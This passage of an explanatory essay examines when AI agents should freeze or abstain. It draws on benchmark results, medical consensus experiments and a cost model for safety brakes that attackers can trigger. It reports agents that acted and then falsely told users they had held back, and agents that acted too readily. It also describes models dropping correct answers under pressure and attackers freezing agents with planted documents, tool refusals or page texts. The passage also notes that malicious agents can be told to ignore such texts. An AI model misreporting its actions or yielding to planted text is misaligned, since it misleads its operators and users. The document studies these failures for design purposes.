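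The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 percent of the pairs. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6 percent of the sound tasks and held back on 59.1 percent of the others. Only Claude Opus 4.7 was better at holding back than at acting. Some failures on sound tasks came from lack of skill, so the models stopped needlessly on fewer than a fifth of those tasks, and they more often erred by acting too readily.

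In 2.6 percent of the runs where it should have stopped, the agent acted and then told the user it had held back. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. An operator who counts freezes from the agent's reports would miss these cases.

Outsiders can use an agent's tools to influence when it stops. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested agents on questions that their search tool could not answer. When an ordinary tool returned irrelevant passages, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 24.4 percent of the time. When the tool refused instead, they declined 83.7 percent of the time, and their rate of wrong answers fell from 64.5 to 10.5 percent. Adding an instruction to the prompt without changing the tool raised the share of declined questions only to 32.3 percent. An attacker who controls such a tool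 could probably use false refusals to stop the same agents from answering questions that do have an answer, but these figures cover only unanswerable ones.

The tool's refusal hardly affected the more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which declined to answer 3.2 percent of the time instead of 1.4 percent. That makes them harder to freeze in this way, but it also means they usually answered despite a correct warning.

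In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), small search agents that were free to answer without evidence stopped searching whether or not their search results were good. A high quit rate alone is therefore weak evidence that an agent is careful.

### Eight answers that agree and are wrong

Stopping when its models disagree does not protect an agent from a mistake they all share. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, studied how often such shared mistakes occur in a system that answers multiple-choice medical questions. The system takes eight answers, each with a written explanation, from one fairly small model. If the answers differ, it searches medical texts for evidence on the disputed points and asks again, for up to eight rounds, until all eight agree. Because the answers come from one model, they are less independent than answers from eight different models would be.

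Final agreement barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Wang and colleagues measure this by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher agreement score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the result for final agreement was 0.512, largely because the system stops as soon as all the models agree, so nearly every answer ends up unanimous. Agreement in the first round, which reflects how quickly the models agreed, was more informative, at 0.677.

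All eight answers agreed immediately on 746 of the MedQA questions (59 percent), and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them. On a much harder set of expert questions, 79 percent of the immediately unanimous answers were wrong. Because a method that looks for disagreement can't catch these errors, the researchers tried to create disagreement on such questions.

1. They asked the model to write search queries for evidence against its unanimous answer.
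2. The system retrieved up to eight documents with those queries.
3. The model answered eight more times with the documents in front of it. The instructions asked it to re-examine the answer but not to change it unless the evidence warranted it.
4. The consensus counted as overturned if a majority no longer gave the original answer.

In one case, a stroke patient developed pneumonia after a week in hospital. All eight answers named a bacterium that typically causes pneumonia outside hospitals. The new queries were about infections caught in hospital, and all eight answers then changed to the correct bacterium.

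Across three sets of questions, counter-evidence overturned 14.0 to 26.5 percent of wrong consensus answers and 3.3 to 5.5 percent of correct ones. Control runs on MedQA show that the documents caused the reversals.

| What the model received | Wrong consensus overturned | Correct consensus overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-evidence and a request to re-examine | 14.0% | 4.2% |
| Request to re-examine only | 0% | 0% |
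| Unrelated documents and the same request | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Counter-evidence and a neutral request | 12.0% | 3.6% |

Counter-evidence was more than three times as likely to overturn a wrong consensus as a correct one, but far more of the consensuses were correct. On MedQA it overturned about 14 wrong answers and 27 right ones, so a system that adopted the new answers would do worse than before, even if all 14 corrections were right. A system that declined to answer whenever its consensus was overturned would reduce its error rate only from 13.4 to 12.2 percent.

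At the MedQA rates, an overturned consensus is more likely to be wrong than right only if more than 23 percent of the unanimous answers are wrong, so the test is most useful on questions the model often gets wrong. Its usefulness also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned up to 28.3 percent of its correct answers under the same pressure.

### What the guarantee covers

Wang and colleagues use the results of this test to decide which unanimous answers the system should release. They score each question by combining how many of the eight new answers match the original with how well the eight original explanations support each other. The system releases an answer only if its question scores above a cutoff the researchers choose.

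To find the cutoff, they check the system's answers to half of the questions against the correct ones. They set a limit on the error rate, say 15 percent, and try 20 cutoffs, from releasing the top 5 percent of answers to releasing all of them. For each cutoff, they calculate the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly at the limit. They keep the most permissive cutoff for which this probability is at most 0.00125, which is 5 percent divided by 40 to allow for 20 cutoffs on each of two kinds of question. For example, a cutoff that released 42 answers without an error would just pass at a limit of 15 percent, since 0.85 to the power of 42 is about 0.0011.

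The system guarantees, with at least 95 percent probability, that the error rate among released answers is below the limit. This holds even if the score is poor, but the system then releases fewer answers. At a limit of 15 percent, the system released 55 percent of the unanimous answers on MedQA, and 9.0 percent of the released answers were wrong.

Releasing every unanimous answer would have given an error rate of 13.4 percent, already below that limit, so the guarantee adds little there. A limit of 10 percent is a better test. With more questions to calibrate on, the researchers could release 22 percent of the unanimous answers under that guarantee, and 6.5 percent of those were wrong.

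The guarantee assumes that later questions come from the same source as the calibration questions, and it holds only on average. In emergency medicine, 19.1 percent of the released answers were wrong, despite the limit of 15 percent. The guarantee also does not protect against someone who deliberately chooses questions the system gets wrong.

### The price of provoking doubt

An agent that acts only when all its models agree could use the same kind of test before acting. Before accepting (9,4) in the running example, it would look for good evidence that the probability of state G is 0.2 or lower.

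Suppose each answer in the medical results were an action, and the agent did nothing whenever the evidence overturned its consensus. It would avoid 14 bad actions and give up 27 good ones. As a rough guide, the test would be worthwhile if a bad action did more than about 1.9 times as much harm as a good one did good. That is plausible for an irreversible bank transfer but doubtful for routine work, where time also matters. On MedQA, the test took a median of 114 seconds per question, compared with 72 seconds for the original answer.

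Wang and colleagues counted a consensus as overturned only when a majority left it, so an agent that required every model to agree would freeze more often. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer medical questions and then challenged their correct answers with false claims. The models abandoned 6.99 percent of the correct answers. If eight models each did so at that rate, independently of one another, a rule requiring all eight to agree would block 44 percent of good actions. Models tend to fail on the same questions, so the real figure would be somewhere between 7 and 44 percent.

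The share of correct answers that models gave up when challenged ranged from 0.41 percent for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.12 percent for a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Models gave up 9.01 percent when the challenger claimed to be a physician and 5.05 percent when the challenger claimed to be a layperson. Challenges that cited several invented sources were less effective than bare claims, overturning 5.67 percent of correct answers rather than 8.69 percent, perhaps because the models spent more of their reasoning on checking the sources.

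In the control run, by contrast, a request to re-examine the answer changed nothing. That request named no alternative answer and told the model to change only if the evidence warranted it, whereas the challengers in the other experiment asserted a specific falsehood. The wording of a challenge therefore strongly affects what it measures. A designer who wants to test a decision should ask a neutral question and present any counter-evidence only through the documents.

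The documents used as counter-evidence can also be a weak point. The medical system searched a fixed collection of medical texts, which an outsider could not easily change. An agent that searches the open web will also find whatever its opponents have published there. If the agent acts only when all its models agree, opponents could stop it from acting by convincing just one of them.

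## When causing a freeze is a safety brake and when it is an attack

An opponent can stop an agent from acting by planting one convincing document, and an overseer can stop it on seeing that it is about to do harm. Whether the agent should be this easy to stop depends on how dangerous its work is, how much is lost when it stops, and how often people stop it for no good reason.

### A cost model

The following model and its numbers are invented for illustration. An agent works in periods of equal length. In each period, acting is dangerous with probability d, and acting in a dangerous period causes a loss of L. Freezing for a period causes a loss of C, which covers the work not done and any harm caused by not acting.

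Without a brake, the expected loss is dL per period. A brake that fires only in dangerous periods replaces each loss of L with a loss of C, so it gains d(L − C). If an attacker also triggers the brake in a share a of the safe periods, each of those freezes costs C and prevents nothing:

**gain = d(L − C) − (1 − d)aC.**

The table shows the gain per period with d = 0.01 and L = 1,000.

| Cost of a freeze | No attacker | Attacks in a tenth of safe periods | In half | In all |
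|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.95 | 9.46 | 7.48 | 5.00 |
| 20 | 9.80 | 7.82 | −0.10 | −10.00 |
| 100 | 9.00 | −0.90 | −40.50 | −90.00 |

If a freeze does 5 worth of harm, the brake is worth having even when attackers keep the agent frozen all the time. This is only because, without a brake, the agent does 10 worth of damage per period on average and its work is worth at most 5, so the operator would do better to switch it off. An attacker who freezes it constantly does no more harm than switching it off would.

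If a freeze loses the operator 20, the agent is worth running even without a brake, and under constant attack the brake leaves the operator 10 per period worse off than having no brake. The brake is worth having only if attackers trigger it in fewer than about half of the safe periods. In general, a brake is worth having under constant attack only if C, the loss from a freeze, is less than dL.

Designers rarely know d. Suppose each freeze loses 5 units of value, attackers trigger the brake in half of the safe periods, and d is 0.01 under one model and 0.001 under another. The brake gains 7.48 under the first model and loses 1.50 under the second. An agent that acts only when all its models agree would therefore neither install a brake on itself nor remove one it already had.

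### Why the sender's intent doesn't settle the matter

In late August 2023, someone radioed an emergency stop signal to trains near the Polish city of Szczecin. More than 20 trains stopped at about 11:30 pm, and traffic resumed at around 2 am, according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. Similar signals then stopped trains on other lines. Security Affairs' *Poland’s authorities investigate a hacking attack on country’s railways* reports that the radio system had no encryption or authentication and that equipment to imitate the signal costs about $30.

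A railway worker who saw a car stuck on the line would send the same signal as a saboteur, and the train would respond the same way. The consequences don't depend on the motive either. An honest false alarm stops as many trains as a malicious one, and a saboteur might by luck stop a train just before a damaged bridge.

Intent affects how often false stops happen and when. Honest mistakes are more or less random, but an attacker can repeat a stop as often as it works and wait for the moment when it does the most damage. A designer should therefore expect attacks to do more harm than the same number of honest mistakes. The agent still can't tell from this which kind of stop it has received.

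A signal can also be a safety brake and an attack at once. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2025) tested four kinds of text that a website owner could place on a page to halt AI agents that visit it to do harm. They then showed the same texts to GPT-5.2 agents doing harmless tasks.

| Text on the page | Malicious runs halted on first reading | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
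| None | – | 78.66% |
| A direct command | 52.90% | 0.80% |
| A legal notice | 31.88% | 1.60% |
| A text found by a learning algorithm | 49.96% | 22.00% |
| A text optimised against another model | 6.12% | 48.39% |

Lee and colleagues call the near-total collapse under the command and the legal notice "a denial-of-service, not a kill switch". A site owner might still want such a text, depending on which agents visit. If halting a malicious agent does 1,000 units of good and halting a harmless one does 20 units of harm, the learned text does more good than harm once about 3 percent of visiting agents are malicious, and the command once about 4 percent are. This calculation overstates the benefit of the texts, because it counts every halt of a malicious agent as harm prevented, and GPT-5.2 often refuses harmful tasks without any help. The site owner may also ignore the harm of halting harmless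 agents, since it falls on other people.

The texts also tended to work best on the models where a brake was least needed. The legal notice halted GPT-5.2 in 73 percent of the malicious runs in which it read the notice, but it halted a model stripped of its safety training in only 0.16 percent. With Grok-4.3, telling the agent in advance to ignore such signals cut the learned text's success rate from 71 to 31 percent. Someone running a malicious agent can give it that instruction, while an ordinary user probably won't think of it. The experiment ran each test only once. It also made sure the agent always saw the text, so halting rates on real websites would probably be lower.

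### Questions to ask about a freeze

Five questions help to estimate the terms of the model for a particular agent.

1. **Is the baseline harmless?** A paused payment usually is, but a robotaxi stopped in traffic often isn't. The answer largely determines C, and the designer has to count harm to bystanders as well as to the agent's owner.

2. **Who can trigger it?** Anyone on the street can put a cone on a robotaxi, but only a supplier or an intruder can add a hostile model to a system that abstains when its models disagree. The more people who can trigger a freeze, the higher a is likely to be. But a bystander is sometimes the only person who has noticed the danger.

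3. **What does a trigger cost the person who uses it?** In Poland, about $30 of equipment was enough to hold up more than 20 trains for over two hours. Software can be cheaper to freeze. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, found that an attacker who can alter users' requests could make one safety filter block more than 97 percent of them. A trigger that costs more than the attacker gains from it will rarely be misused, even if anyone can reach it.

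4. **How fast can someone release the agent?** This depends on whether the agent accepts the release. Smith speculated that Waymo's staff may still have been able to reach the cars during the blackout, but that the cars rejected everything the staff suggested. A unanimity-gated agent could have this problem if being stopped becomes its new baseline. Every model would then have to agree to start again, including the one that caused the freeze.

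5. **Does the loss grow with time?** A ten-minute delay to a routine report may cost nothing, whereas ten idle minutes on an assembly line cost ten times as much as one. When stopped machines block other machines, the loss can grow faster still. If it grows with the square of the time, one ten-minute freeze does as much damage as a hundred one-minute freezes, so it makes sense to spend money on fast release. If nearly all the damage happens at the moment of stopping, fast release is of little use and the designer should concentrate on preventing false triggers.

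The harm from freezing an agent can depend on what it is doing at the time. Stopping an agent that schedules deliveries may be harmless on most days, but not on a day when it is scheduling vaccines that will spoil if delayed.

### The case for accepting attacks

The best reason to keep a brake that attackers can misuse is that people can recover from lost service but not from some disasters. In the table above, a disaster is a loss of 1,000, after which work continues. Suppose instead that a disaster permanently ends the agent's work, and that each safe period of work is worth 20.

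With d at 0.01, an agent without a brake gets through 99 safe periods on average before the disaster, and earns 1,980. An agent with a brake that attackers trigger in half of the safe periods earns 9.9 per period on average, so it earns the same amount in 200 periods and can then continue. If attackers trigger the brake in nine tenths of the safe periods, the agent takes 1,000 periods to catch up. These figures leave out any damage the disaster does to anyone else.

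So a brake that costs 20 was barely worth having when losses were recoverable, but it is clearly worth having here if the agent will run for long enough. The same argument supports a low threshold for freezing when d is tiny but L is enormous. If L is a million, a freeze that costs 20 is worth accepting in every period if d exceeds 1 in 50,000.

The argument relies on two assumptions. The brake has to stay switched on, and freezing must not itself cause a disaster.

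### Operators switch off brakes that misfire

People often disable a safety device that gets in the way of their work. *An Interlock Bypass Bites Again*, a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2025), describes a refinery that had an automatic safeguard, called an interlock, against low flow. The company knew that operators bypassed it, so it programmed timers to end each bypass after five minutes at low flow. Operators thought five minutes was too short and kept using manual switches that the company had left in place. The interlock was manually bypassed when an accident destroyed a furnace, and replacing the furnace shut the unit down for about a year.

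AIChE's *Keep Critical Safeguards Functional* describes an explosion at a site that had bypassed a high-pressure interlock and disabled the pressure relief valves, which had leaked after opening in the past. The explosion and the hot caustic liquid it released injured 29 people.

Designers can weaken a brake for the same reason. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but then held back from braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the system sounded an alert and began only a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake hard when that would merely soften a collision. By the time the system recognised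 the emergency, avoiding the collision would have taken harder braking than the design allowed, although braking sooner might have reduced the speed of impact. Two other failures also contributed to the crash. The system had failed for more than four seconds to predict the pedestrian's path, and the human operator was looking at a phone.

These cases involved ordinary nuisances and fears of false alarms, not attackers. An attacker could exploit the same habit by causing false stops until the operators disable the brake, then doing the harm it was meant to prevent. In the model, a brake with a freeze cost of 20 and attacks in a fifth of the safe periods gains 5.84 per period. If the operators respond by bypassing it three quarters of the time, the gain falls to 1.46. A designer who accepts constant attacks because the brake would still be worth 5 per period is therefore relying on operators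 to tolerate an agent that never works.

### When standing still is the disaster

The other assumption fails when people depend on the agent in an emergency. Suppose a freeze normally causes a loss of 5, but in one safe period out of a hundred it causes a further loss of 1,000, for example because the agent dispatches ambulances. The average loss from freezing in a safe period rises to 15, and a brake under constant attack loses 4.9 per period instead of gaining 5.

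An attacker can cancel the brake's entire gain by triggering it only in those rare periods, which lowers the average payoff by 9.95 per period. If acting at the wrong moment and freezing at the wrong moment are equally harmful and equally common, an attacker who can recognise when freezing is harmful can cause as much harm as the brake prevents.

As with the car at the dark traffic signal, unanimity helps only if the agent's models include the harm of doing nothing.

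### What a frozen agent doesn't learn

In *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, Manski (2013) points out that institutions that favor the status quo may never learn whether the alternatives are better. He proposes adaptive diversification, in which a planner divides people between treatments and adjusts the shares as results come in. He also extends the idea to voting and to negotiations between two parties.

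A unanimity-gated agent has the same difficulty. From (5,5), it refuses (10,1) because that option is worth only 4.6 at p = 0.4. Suppose the state of the world never changes, and the agent could find out which state it is in by trying the option on a tenth of its work for one period. At p = 0.4, the trial lowers the expected payoff for that period by 0.04. If the state is G, the agent can switch completely and gain 5 in every later period. At p = 0.4, the expected gain from even one later period is 2, so the trial is better under every model.

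An agent that judges each period separately refuses the trial, because it counts only the loss of 0.04. If the state is G, the agent never learns this and gives up 5 per period indefinitely. Anyone who can freeze the agent before the trial can cause the same outcome, and the freeze helps preserve the disagreement that caused it.

Trials are a poor way to handle the worst dangers, though. A company can test a new supplier on a tenth of its orders, but if even one copy of an agent releases a dangerous pathogen, the disaster has already happened. Similarly, the only way to refute the dissenting model in Cohen and Hutter's proof is to cause the event it predicts. Manski's argument is therefore strongest where mistakes are small and reversible.

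### Remedies

The next table shows four remedies applied to the brake with a freeze cost of 20. The numbers are again invented, and each remedy has a plausible drawback.

| Remedy | No attacker | Attacks in half of safe periods | In all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.80 | −0.10 | −10.00 |
| Authentication, which also shuts out a fifth of real warnings | 7.84 | 7.84 | 7.84 |
| Limits on inputs, which cap attacks at a tenth of safe periods and lose a tenth of real warnings | 8.82 | 6.84 | 6.84 |
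| A safe fallback, which cuts the cost of a freeze to 5 | 9.95 | 7.48 | 5.00 |
| Freezes that end after a fifth of the time, when a tenth of dangers last longer | 8.96 | 6.98 | 5.00 |

**Authentication** means that the agent obeys a stop signal only if it can verify who sent it. Lee and colleagues similarly suggest an authenticated channel through which websites could state rules that visiting agents must follow. Given the numbers in the table, authentication is worthwhile if attackers would otherwise trigger the brake in more than about a tenth of safe periods. Below that, blocking warnings from unverified senders does more harm than the attacks would.

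Authentication is hard to add later. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, warns that a weakly authenticated link between devices at the two ends of a train lets attackers send their own brake commands, which could stop the train suddenly or make its brakes fail. Siemens, one of the affected manufacturers, says no software fix is currently planned. The advisory also shows why commands that release or disable a brake need at least as much protection as commands that apply it.

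An authenticated signal can still come from a dishonest sender. In *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland*, Zubrzycka-Wasil of Poland's Supreme Audit Office describes 30 trains that would not run after a competitor of their manufacturer had serviced them. Hackers hired by the service company found software that could immobilise a train after it had spent more than ten days at a competing workshop. They suspected that the manufacturer had programmed the faults to win back the maintenance work. The audit office did not investigate, so the motive remains an allegation. If the allegation is true, the freeze came from a supplier entitled to install software on the trains, and authentication would not have stopped it.

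**Limits on untrusted inputs** reduce how much outsiders can do without excluding them. An agent could let a web page raise doubts about one purchase without letting it stop all purchases, or cap the number of freezes that any one source can cause, though an attacker with many accounts can get around such a cap. A designer might also forbid outside sources from adding models to the agent's set, but this would not block a report that dilates an estimate, like the one about the coin, because such a report adds no model. Senders of stop signals can limit them too. Lee and colleagues suggest that site owners put their texts only on pages where harm is concentrated, such as payment pages and bulk exports, so that agents can carry on elsewhere.

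**A safe fallback** is something better to do than stopping, such as pulling over instead of waiting in a lane, or continuing with read-only work while a payment is on hold. It lowers C for every freeze, so it helps against both honest false alarms and attacks, and nobody has to work out who is responsible. When a good fallback exists, it is the best place to start. However, someone may want the agent to use the fallback, as the maker of the brand-name drug would if the fallback were its own product. The fallback also has to work in the conditions that cause freezes.

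**Time limits** end a freeze unless someone renews it. They work well against a trigger that is expensive to repeat. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that attackers don't trigger the brake again when it expires, but with $30 of radio equipment they would. A time limit also lets the agent resume while a long-lasting danger is still there. In the example, the average loss from this is 1 per period, so the limit is worth having only if attackers would otherwise trigger the brake in more than about 5 percent of safe periods.

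Combining remedies avoids some of these drawbacks. Anyone may stop the agent briefly, which loses, say, 1, but only an authenticated person who has checked the situation may extend the stop. If the checkers are always right, this gains 9.79 per period without an attacker and 8.80 under constant attack, which is better than any single remedy in the table when attacks are frequent. It requires enough people to do the checking. An attacker who stops a thousand agents at once can create the same queue as the blackout in San Francisco, and each brief stop then lasts until somebody gets to it. The designer has to decide in advance whether the agent should resume if nobody responds to a stop. If it resumes, attackers can hide a real danger among false alarms, and if it stays stopped, they can freeze it for as long as they keep the queue full.
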